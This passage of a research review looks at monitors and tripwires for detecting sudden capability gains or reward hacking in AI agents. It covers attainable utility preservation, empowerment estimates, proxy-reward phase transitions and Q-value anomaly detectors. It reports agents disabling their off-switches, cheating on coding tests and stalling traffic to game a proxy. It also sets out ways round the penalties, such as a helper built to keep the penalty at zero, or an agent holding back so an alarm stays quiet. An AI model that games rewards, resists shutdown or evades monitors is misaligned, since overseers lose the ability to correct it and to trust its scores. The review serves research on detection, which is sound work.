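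Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and it earned 1 for completing its task within 20 steps. It lost 2 points, which it never saw, if it caused a particular side effect:

- In Options, the agent could push a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, it could bump into a person.
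- In Correction, it could disable its off-switch, which would otherwise shut it down after two steps.
- In Offset, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for the reward and then put it back.
- In Interference, it could block a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 auxiliary goals by default, each of which assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. It learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes. The full version of AUP then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The other versions each changed one part of this design.

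| Version | Worlds passed | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | 5 | None |
| Penalises only falls in the estimates | 4 | Correction |
| Compares only one step of inaction, without a model | 4 | Correction |
| Compares with never having acted at all | 4 | Offset |
| Compares with the starting state | 3 | Correction, Interference |
| No penalty | 2 | Options, Damage, Correction |

The result of penalising only falls explains why AUP penalises changes in both directions. An agent that is switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises its auxiliary estimates compared with waiting, and a penalty on falls alone doesn't discourage this. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it, unlike the shutdown-seeking designs. Penalising both directions discourages the agent from either causing or preventing its own shutdown.

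The one-step version failed because it compared disabling the switch now with disabling it slightly later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, since the agent can still disable the switch afterwards. The difference is 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would give 250. Full AUP includes the shutdown in its calculation because it compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout. An alarm would need the same kind of lookahead, and outside a gridworld it would have to rely on an imperfect model.

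As few as five random goals were enough for good results. Turner and colleagues infer that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. This is encouraging for tripwires, because developers might not need to guess which goals a dangerous ability would serve. But the side effect is a gain in the agent's power in only one of the five worlds, Correction, which has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's plain-language account of the experiments.

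### A larger test, mostly of damage

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward didn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

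The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large, because random rewards for every state would have taken far too long to learn in a world this large. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this goal and another 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

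| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one meaningless goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so the damage will change the value estimates for almost any goal. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. The penalty weight also had to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when the weight was too high.

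These results are about damage, so they provide little evidence about whether the estimates would rise when an agent gains power. In a note added in 2021, Turner wrote that he expected AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, such as on the other side of the world, because those effects may not change the agent's own prospects. That would be a serious limitation for an agent that works over the internet.

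### Growing stronger while the estimates stay flat

In 2020 Turner described how a capable agent could get around the auxiliary estimates. Suppose the auxiliary goal is survival. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, reduces the agent's chances of survival to their original level. The agent's survival estimate doesn't change, but it may now be far better at achieving its own goal and have much more power over people.

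Turner's main fix was to use the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal, because the agent can't get better at achieving its own goal without improving its true prospects for that goal. The measure then uses the agent's ordinary value estimate. Turner also proposed ignoring immediate reward, counting only increases, and dividing each increase by how much the agent would lose by waiting instead of following its best plan.

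The new divisor helps when an agent already expects to do well. Suppose waiting leaves the agent's estimate at 9.8 out of 10 and seizing a resource raises it to 9.95. The old formula gives 0.15 ÷ 9.8, or about 0.015, the same as the routine action. If the seizure is the agent's best plan, the new formula gives about 1, because the rise is everything the agent would lose by waiting. But a harmless action also scores about 1 if it is the best plan and pays off later. The designers can adjust a penalty to allow for this, but an alarm would go off almost constantly for a competent agent.

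Turner tried the repaired formula on Correction, still with a one-step comparison. The agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas with the original one-step version it did so at any λ up to 1.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described a way around the repaired version too, though someone named Ofer had pointed out the problem first. The agent builds a helper to pursue its goal, designed so that pausing construction never changes the expected result. Acting and waiting are then equally valuable at every step, so the penalty is zero throughout. Once built, the helper can restrain the agent to keep later penalties at zero while the helper itself gains power. Turner largely accepted the objection and saw the underlying problem as the agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions. Comparing the agent's value estimates over time, rather than comparing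 acting with waiting, might still catch the trick if the estimate rises when the agent discovers that it can build the helper.

By 2022 Turner considered AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he was a little more positive and suggested that it might help train language-model agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions, though asking the agents to do so might also work.

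Later designs reuse parts of the method. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an extended form of AUP as one of five objectives in strict order of priority. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any set of evaluators and adjusts λ automatically as the agent works.

Another approach measures people's power instead of the agent's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) roughly counts the goals a person can achieve, given what that person knows and how others behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that reliable options should count for more, so that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Both treat human power as something for an AI to protect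 or increase, but a sharp fall in it could also trigger an alarm. A helper like the one Armstrong described could not avoid this alarm just by keeping the agent's own estimate flat. But the alarm would need a good model of human goals and decisions, which AUP was designed not to need.

### Empowerment and the login test

Language-model agents usually lack auxiliary Q-values, but researchers can estimate a related quantity called empowerment from records of the agents' behavior. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens later. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two doors that lead to different rooms, its choice carries one bit of information about where it will end up. If both doors are locked, the choice carries none. Turner and colleagues objected in 2019 that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the available actions.

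Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator of empowerment that works on text. It learns to predict later observations both from the current observation alone and from that observation together with the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the estimate. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in two kinds of puzzle small enough for those values to be calculated exactly.

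The estimates also responded to a known change in ability. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, average empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Restoring the instruction would therefore be a capability gain that shows up in the estimate. But these are averages over hundreds of runs, and a tripwire has to work on a single run.

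The test closest to a tripwire involved access to an account. Song and colleagues changed a simulated shop-administration website so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative scores come from the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username gives no access without the correct password. The estimator gave valid logins higher scores even though logging in earned no reward in itself and nobody had labelled the step as important.

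This is good evidence that estimated empowerment rises when an agent gains access, but weaker evidence that the estimate would work as an alarm. The agents had permission to log in and were told in their instructions where to find the passwords. The experiment compared valid with invalid login attempts, but the false alarm rate would depend on how often ordinary clicks score as high as valid logins. The estimator also learns from recorded runs, so it can identify a login as important only if those runs show what agents do afterwards. It may have no such data for a completely new ability.

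Some of the estimator's errors would matter less to a tripwire than to a benchmark. On a simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B scored high even though it did badly on its tasks. In 43 of 106 runs it had left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit, apparently out of confusion. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated, but a tripwire should go off when an agent leaves its test environment. The errors in a customer-service test would be less useful. All the models failed at least 93% of their tasks there, and the smaller ones scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages.

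Developers can't get the same estimate by asking a language model. Given a definition of empowerment and data on the agent's moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the agent's empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25. Language models can instead read an agent's logs and judge its behaviour directly. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in frontier models, five specialised judges looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources and concealing actions. They raised too many false alarms, and the researchers had to correct their scores using human annotations.

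Because the estimator is separate from the agent, the agent can't lower the estimate by stating a false forecast. But the estimate reflects how the agent behaves, so the agent could still lower it by holding back. If the agent found a password and didn't use it, for example, the estimate might rise little or not at all. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and do, so an agent that had become good at manipulating people might not set off the alarm either.

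## Simulated agents whose behaviour shifts suddenly as they grow

Pan and colleagues provided the clearest early evidence that agents' behaviour can change abruptly as they improve. They trained simulated agents on flawed rewards, varied how capable the agents were, and measured both the proxy reward and the true one. If behaviour only worsened gradually, an alarm for sudden rises in predicted success would add little, because people would have time to notice the decline.

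### Nine flawed rewards

The agents drove a few cars in simulated traffic, set COVID restrictions for a city, dosed insulin for a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these four tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced the intended measure, such as by using average speed instead of commuting time. One covered too small an area, measuring speed only near a junction.

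Each agent trained on the proxy reward alone. The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Further experiments varied the length of training in Riverraid, how precisely a car could accelerate, and the amount of COVID testing, which determines how well the agent can track infections.

In the clearest example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a slip road, and a model of human driving controls the other cars. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learn to keep the car stopped on the slip road. The highway cars, which are far more numerous, no longer have to brake, so average speed rises. Average commuting time also rises, because the stopped car never arrives.

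The gain in the proxy, average speed, can be small. In an invented example, 20 highway cars and one merging car each have 1,800 metres to travel. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 18 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 20 metres per second and take 90 seconds. Average speed rises by about 6%, from 18 to 19 metres per second. If the stopped car takes an hour to get through, the average commute rises from 100 seconds to 257.

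Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same traffic simulator and found that an agent trained to maximise average speed had a true reward about 25 times as bad as that of a standard model of human driving.

### Five falls and four sudden shifts

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
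| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health given too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
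| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a particular network size while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, after sudden changes in physics such as water freezing. Longer training also eventually lowered the true reward in the Riverraid case with too little weight on smooth movement.

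A proxy can look sound before this happens. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for fully trained agents, in every case they checked except the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

Some of the shifts were not clearly bad. In the COVID task, the larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a political penalty for acting without a visible reason. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. An alarm can show that an agent has found a new way to score well, but a person still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

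### What a value alarm would have shown

Each agent had a critic of the same size as the network that chose its actions, but Pan and colleagues do not report the critics' estimates, so we can only infer from the rewards what an alarm would have shown. A critic trained on average speed learns to predict average speed, so its estimate should be higher past the transition, where commutes are longer. An unexpected rise in the estimate would be a warning, but a steady high estimate would not, and could even reassure the developers.

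The alarm would have to compare agents with each other. Pan and colleagues trained each network separately, so no agent crossed the threshold in the middle of a trip. Once the large network has finished training, its critic's value estimates already account for the car stopping, so the TD errors on each trip should average about zero. The jump would appear only if someone compared the large agent's estimate with the small agent's in the same starting traffic. They would also need to know how much improvement to expect, because larger networks often get more reward for legitimate reasons. In the invented example, the alarm would have to distinguish a 6% rise from that ordinary improvement.

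Even this comparison would miss some of the failures. When Pan and colleagues let the cars accelerate more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More COVID testing had a similar effect, though the true reward fell slightly. The agents had found more harmful ways to earn the same score, so an accurate critic's estimate of that score would have stayed level.

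### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't use value estimates. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector a trusted policy and a set of other policies, and the detector has to decide which of the others are bad. A policy is an agent's learned way of choosing actions. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

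The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every day in the COVID task and every ten steps in traffic. At each pause they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. They measure the difference with one of two standard formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The policy's anomaly score is either the average difference over the run or the range, which is the largest difference minus the smallest. The AUROCs were:

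| Task and flaw | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merge, speed near the merge only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merge, speed replaces commute | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. In the COVID task, the average did badly and the range did well, perhaps because the bad policies differed from the trusted one on only a few important days. For example, a bad policy might differ by 0.29 on 10 days out of 200 and by 0.01 on the rest, which gives an average difference of 0.024. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a higher average, so it looks more suspicious. The range ranks the two correctly because it is 0.28 for the bad policy and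 0 for the harmless one.

These scores are rough. The first task has seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.81 means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled all the policies and left out the ambiguous ones. About half of the remaining 74 were bad, a far higher proportion than a developer would expect in practice.

Comparing actions also has the more basic weakness that small differences in action can add up to large differences in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues show that an insulin policy can choose doses much as a trusted one does, tending only to give slightly less, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also trained agents with a penalty for straying from a trusted policy. In the insulin task, a penalty on differences in action gave a true reward of −73,400 at best, no better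 than the trusted policy's −72,600. A penalty that also covered the situations the agent reached gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward. Although these were training penalties, the results suggest that a detector should compare glucose levels as well as doses.

A comparison with a trusted agent could catch cases where the proxy reward stays flat, which a value alarm would miss. But it would also react to harmless improvements, because an agent has to act differently to perform better. A similar recent method avoids this by testing only for reward hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on a language model that did not hack its coding tests, and the monitor identified hacking passages in a later version of the model with an AUROC of 0.995.

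### Whether larger systems also jump

Language models do not always show sudden shifts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models against a proxy reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. The true reward followed a smooth curve. When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true reward was d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the gain peaks at d = 5 and is gone by d = 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout and nothing in it marks the point where the true reward starts to fall, so an alarm for sudden rises would probably not go off.

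Gao and colleagues compared two language models and found that the larger did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also found smooth growth with newer models, and showed that the amount of human preference data limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other patterns, in which the true reward improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers.

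Coding models trained with flawed tests behave more like Pan's agents. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) gave models tests that they could pass by cheating, for example by submitting an object that counts as equal to any answer. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) cheated in 8% of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48%, and one with 14 billion in 65%. Three sizes are too few to show how sharp the threshold is. During the largest model's training, the share of the flawed tests it passed rose to 86%, while the share of the complete tests it passed peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

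Beigi and colleagues also found an early warning in this experiment. They showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass the test while failing the task. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well rose above 35% at about training step 124, some 40 steps before sustained cheating began. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with the highest scores on these questions were cheating in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with the lowest. The 35% threshold describes these runs, and a developer would have to choose a threshold in advance. The questions test whether the model understands its scoring, which is related to a value estimate but not the same.

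The change can also be gradual within a single training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an AI judge with a deliberate bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. In one of the six, its start could be placed anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, and giving them the proxy score did not make them more accurate. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones found all six. A high or rising score was evidently not enough to detect hacking without a way to see what had changed.

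Greater capability does not always bring more reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although the gap never closed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that work with images, but still some at 32 billion parameters. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking generally declined as models solved more problems, with exceptions, but could not rule out that it had merely moved to harder tasks. These models differ in much more than size, and the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to draw any general conclusion about scale from such comparisons.

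Small models can help predict when hacking will become common in a larger one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The onset varied between training recipes and between repeats of the same recipe, and models that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner. Still, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of the larger model. The method requires a known loophole and a way to recognise hacking, so developers could use it to decide when to watch closely for a familiar problem, but not to anticipate a new one.

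How much reward a model can earn honestly also affects when it turns to hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models solved problems legitimately for a period before returning to hacking. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards training made them return to it sooner. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to it. This pattern would suit a value alarm, because an agent that earns little from honest work should have a low value estimate, which leaves room for a visible rise when it finds a shortcut.

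## Q-values as anomaly detectors in control tasks

Critics are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where new abilities tend to lead an agent. To address this, researchers first measured how much several Q-value estimates disagree, instead of how high they are. They tested this on small control tasks such as crossing a gridworld, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole.

### Disagreement between estimates

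Suppose the parcel robot's network produces ten separate Q-values for turning left. In a familiar corridor they range from 4.9 to 5.1, and in a corridor the robot has never entered they range from 1 to 9. The average is 5 both times, but the wide spread is a sign that the estimates in the new corridor are unreliable. Training pulls the estimates together only in situations covered by its data, so they tend to vary more elsewhere.

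Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether uncertainty in Q-values can reveal unfamiliar situations. They used a Q-learning agent, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. The agent had to cross a 12 by 4 grid from a random start in the left half to a random goal in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. Its network had ten sets of outputs, each trained on a different random sample of about a fifth of the data. For the test, the researchers swapped the two halves, so that the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. Over 10,000 training episodes, disagreement among the ten sets' estimates fell in the original grid and was higher in the mirrored one throughout. Another method, which switches off random parts of a single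 network and repeats the estimate, was unreliable because at some stages of training it showed less uncertainty in the mirrored grid than in the original.

A year later, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an automatic threshold, set one standard deviation above the average disagreement on the training data. They also added a lunar lander whose landing pad moved further and further from its training position. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar situations that it catches. In the gridworld, the versions with ten sets of outputs scored from 0.67, when the world had changed least, to 0.96. On the lander, the best score was 0.90. The switching-off method never scored above 0.74 in the gridworld or 0.48 on the lander.

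The lowest of the good scores is not very impressive, because a detector that flags everything also has an F1 of 0.67 if half of the test situations are unfamiliar. The threshold is too low for stopping an agent. If disagreement followed a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary situations would exceed it, so the robot would stop roughly once every six steps.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro measured the spread of Q-values across separately trained networks in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the pole was four times as long as in training, the AUROC was 0.99 in the best of five trials but 0.88 on average. In the video game Pong, with blurred or noisy images, even the best trials had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.91.

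*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that any change in how the environment behaves must change the correct Q-values, so disagreement among critics is guaranteed to reveal it. The proof doesn't establish this, because it uses an upper bound on the effect of the change where it needs a lower bound. The claim also fails in simple cases. For example, if a corridor now leads to a different but equally good chute, the correct Q-values stay the same. Even when the correct values do change, critics trained only on the old conditions may all agree on the old answer.

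### High Q-values that are wrong

Disagreement has no direction. It can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but not whether the agent will do better or worse there. A tripwire for capability gains also needs the level of the estimate, which is harder to trust. One reason lies in the rule that a Q-learning agent uses to update its estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

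- *s* and *a* are the situation and the action, and *r* is the reward that followed.
- *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there.
- γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards.
- α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves each time.

The part in brackets is the TD error. Taking the highest Q-value biases the estimates upward. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, because the maximum selects the action with the highest error. The update then passes the excess back to the estimate for the previous situation. In an endless task with fresh errors of this size at every step and γ at 0.9, the bias would settle at about 14.

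This bias varies with the agent's location, which makes it more harmful than a constant bias would be. It is about 0.6 with two actions and 1.5 with ten, so the robot's estimate rises by about 1 when it moves from a two-action junction to a ten-action one. The bias also grows with the size of the errors. If their standard deviation goes from 1 to 3 in an unfamiliar room, the highest of ten estimates rises by about 3.1 on average. That would trigger the robot's +3 tripwire even though no action is worth more than before.

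The standard correction is Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010), which uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so the score averages 0. TD3 (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Its values tend to be slightly too low, which is usually safer for learning but could hide a small real rise in value.

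Estimates can also grow without limit during training. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example with two situations, no rewards and a single adjustable number, *w*. The critic's estimate is *w* for the first situation and 2*w* for the second, which follows it. If *w* is 1 and γ is 0.99, the TD error for the first situation is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, so the update raises *w*. This also raises the estimate for the second situation, which makes the next error larger. If every update comes from the first situation and α is 0.1, *w* passes 100 within 50 updates, even though the true value of both situations is 0.

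All the TD errors in this example are positive and growing, as they might be during a series of real capability gains. Comparing the estimates with the actual rewards would expose the problem. A common remedy is to calculate the target from an older copy of the network that is replaced only occasionally, which slows the feedback but does not always prevent it. Another is to limit the influence of very large errors. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) recommends a training penalty that grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors, so that the critic is less likely to overshoot.

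A critic can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar situation, as with the robot's imaginary door. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that used Q-values to choose among skills such as picking, placing, pulling and pushing. In some unfamiliar situations, the robot failed because it chose an unusable skill with a mistakenly high Q-value. The spread of estimates across several Q-networks was about ten times as large for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones, whether the predicted value was high or low. A threshold on this spread, set separately for each skill, could therefore catch the unfamiliar cases without stopping the robot in ordinary ones.

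Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals with the same problem during training by lowering the estimated values of actions that aren't in the training data. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also lower the estimate for a route that the agent has just become able to use, so the critic would underestimate the gain that the tripwire is supposed to detect.

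For similar reasons, a tripwire should not ignore a rise just because disagreement is high, since a real gain may look as uncertain as an imaginary one. Disagreement would be more useful for deciding what to do after an alarm. If the estimates all show a similar rise, investigators can start by looking for a new ability or a loophole in the reward, but if the estimates are far apart, it makes sense to check first whether the reward is real.

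### Adding up small surprises

The robot's +3 tripwire would miss an ability that improves its prospects a little at a time. A cumulative sum, which factory inspectors have used since the 1950s to notice slow changes in quality, can catch this. Applied to TD errors, the formula is:

new total = max(0, old total + TD error − *k*)

The allowance *k* is a small number that keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Taking the maximum with 0 means a long run of poor results can't cancel out a later improvement.

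Suppose the robot becomes slightly more capable, and its average TD error rises from 0 to 0.3. With *k* at 0.1, the total grows by about 0.2 a step and reaches a threshold of 2 after about ten steps. By then the robot has done about 3 points better than its critic predicted, with the gain spread over those ten steps.

How well this works depends on how noisy the TD errors are. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and there is no real change, the alarm would go off about once in 140,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.2, but roughly every dozen steps with a standard deviation of 1. The designers could raise the threshold or the allowance, but then a real gain would take longer to detect.

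Designers can set the threshold from ordinary runs. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, chose one that should trigger an alarm in only 1% of normal episodes. They compared their detector, DEXTER, with an older one on noise that changed in pattern but not in strength, so that each error resembled the one before. Neither detector used Q-values. On the pole-balancing task, a cumulative sum of DEXTER's scores found the change in 13 to 23 steps on average, while a cumulative sum of the older detector's scores took 79 to 199. Adding up scores therefore helps only if the scores respond to the change.

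Most of this work is meant to detect problems, but *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) gives one cumulative sum for detecting a rise in average reward and another for detecting a fall, and recommends running both if the direction is unknown. After an alarm, the agent starts learning again under the new conditions. An alarm for a rise is close to a capability tripwire, but it goes off only after the reward itself has risen, whereas a TD error can rise earlier.

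### Frozen and learning critics

The cumulative sum reached its threshold because the critic's error stayed constant. If the critic keeps learning while the agent runs, the error shrinks and the signal fades. For example, if each update removes a tenth of the error, the TD errors are 0.30, 0.27, 0.243 and so on, falling below the allowance of 0.1 after 11 steps. The total peaks at just under 1, about half of the threshold, then falls back to 0 without triggering an alarm. With a frozen critic, the same improvement triggers an alarm after ten steps.

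A large, sudden gain would still show up in a learning critic, at least briefly, just as the robot's first unexpected delivery produced a reading of +5. A frozen critic would repeat that reading at every delivery, giving an inattentive operator more chances to notice it.

Some existing monitors prepare a critic or a similar model in advance. *DeepADMR* trains a critic specifically to have small one-step TD errors under normal conditions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The system detects a change when either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. This average adapts over time, as a learning critic does, so a slow enough change could pass unnoticed.

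Freezing the critic has drawbacks too. The agent is supposed to improve during training, so a frozen critic will soon flag surprises constantly. In deployment, it may become outdated for harmless reasons, such as a new warehouse layout. Developers could let the agent's own critic keep learning and run a frozen copy beside it. They would replace the copy only after a person has reviewed the changes, because replacing it automatically would make any new ability part of the baseline. This advice is based on arithmetic, and an experiment comparing the two kinds of critic would be more convincing.

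### OOD-RL-Bench

Later detectors mostly monitored the agent's surroundings directly instead of using its values. The baseline detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), for example, predict future observations and measure how wrong the predictions are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) trained a Q-learning agent to land a simulated lunar module, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through its flights. It compared eight detectors, all fitted to 30 normal flights. None of the eight uses the agent's Q-values either.

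The table gives the best AUROC for each fault. The last column gives the share of normal readings that the same detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty readings.

| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 1% |
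| Every movement exaggerated | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements exaggerated more and more | 0.869 | 49% |
| Sensor readings delayed | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

Faults that made the readings look strange were easy to detect. Delayed readings were hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The main-engine fault was also hard to detect. It appears in most detectors' inputs only as an occasional odd movement, and even the detector that takes the chosen action into account did poorly. A dangerous new ability might resemble these two faults more than the easy ones, since an agent that logs in with a stolen password produces the same screens as one with permission.

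A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.87, uses several networks to predict the lander's next state from its current state and action. On average, it raised an alarm 272 steps after the fault began, when only 334 steps remained in total, and it never raised one in time for the main-engine fault. Its threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data, so it raised few false alarms but reacted very late. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.84, but took 49 steps. The benchmark's own cumulative-sum detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

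Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring such detectors, which is to compare readings after the fault with readings before it. Many detectors' readings rise towards the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the researchers instead compared each reading with one from the same moment of a normal flight.

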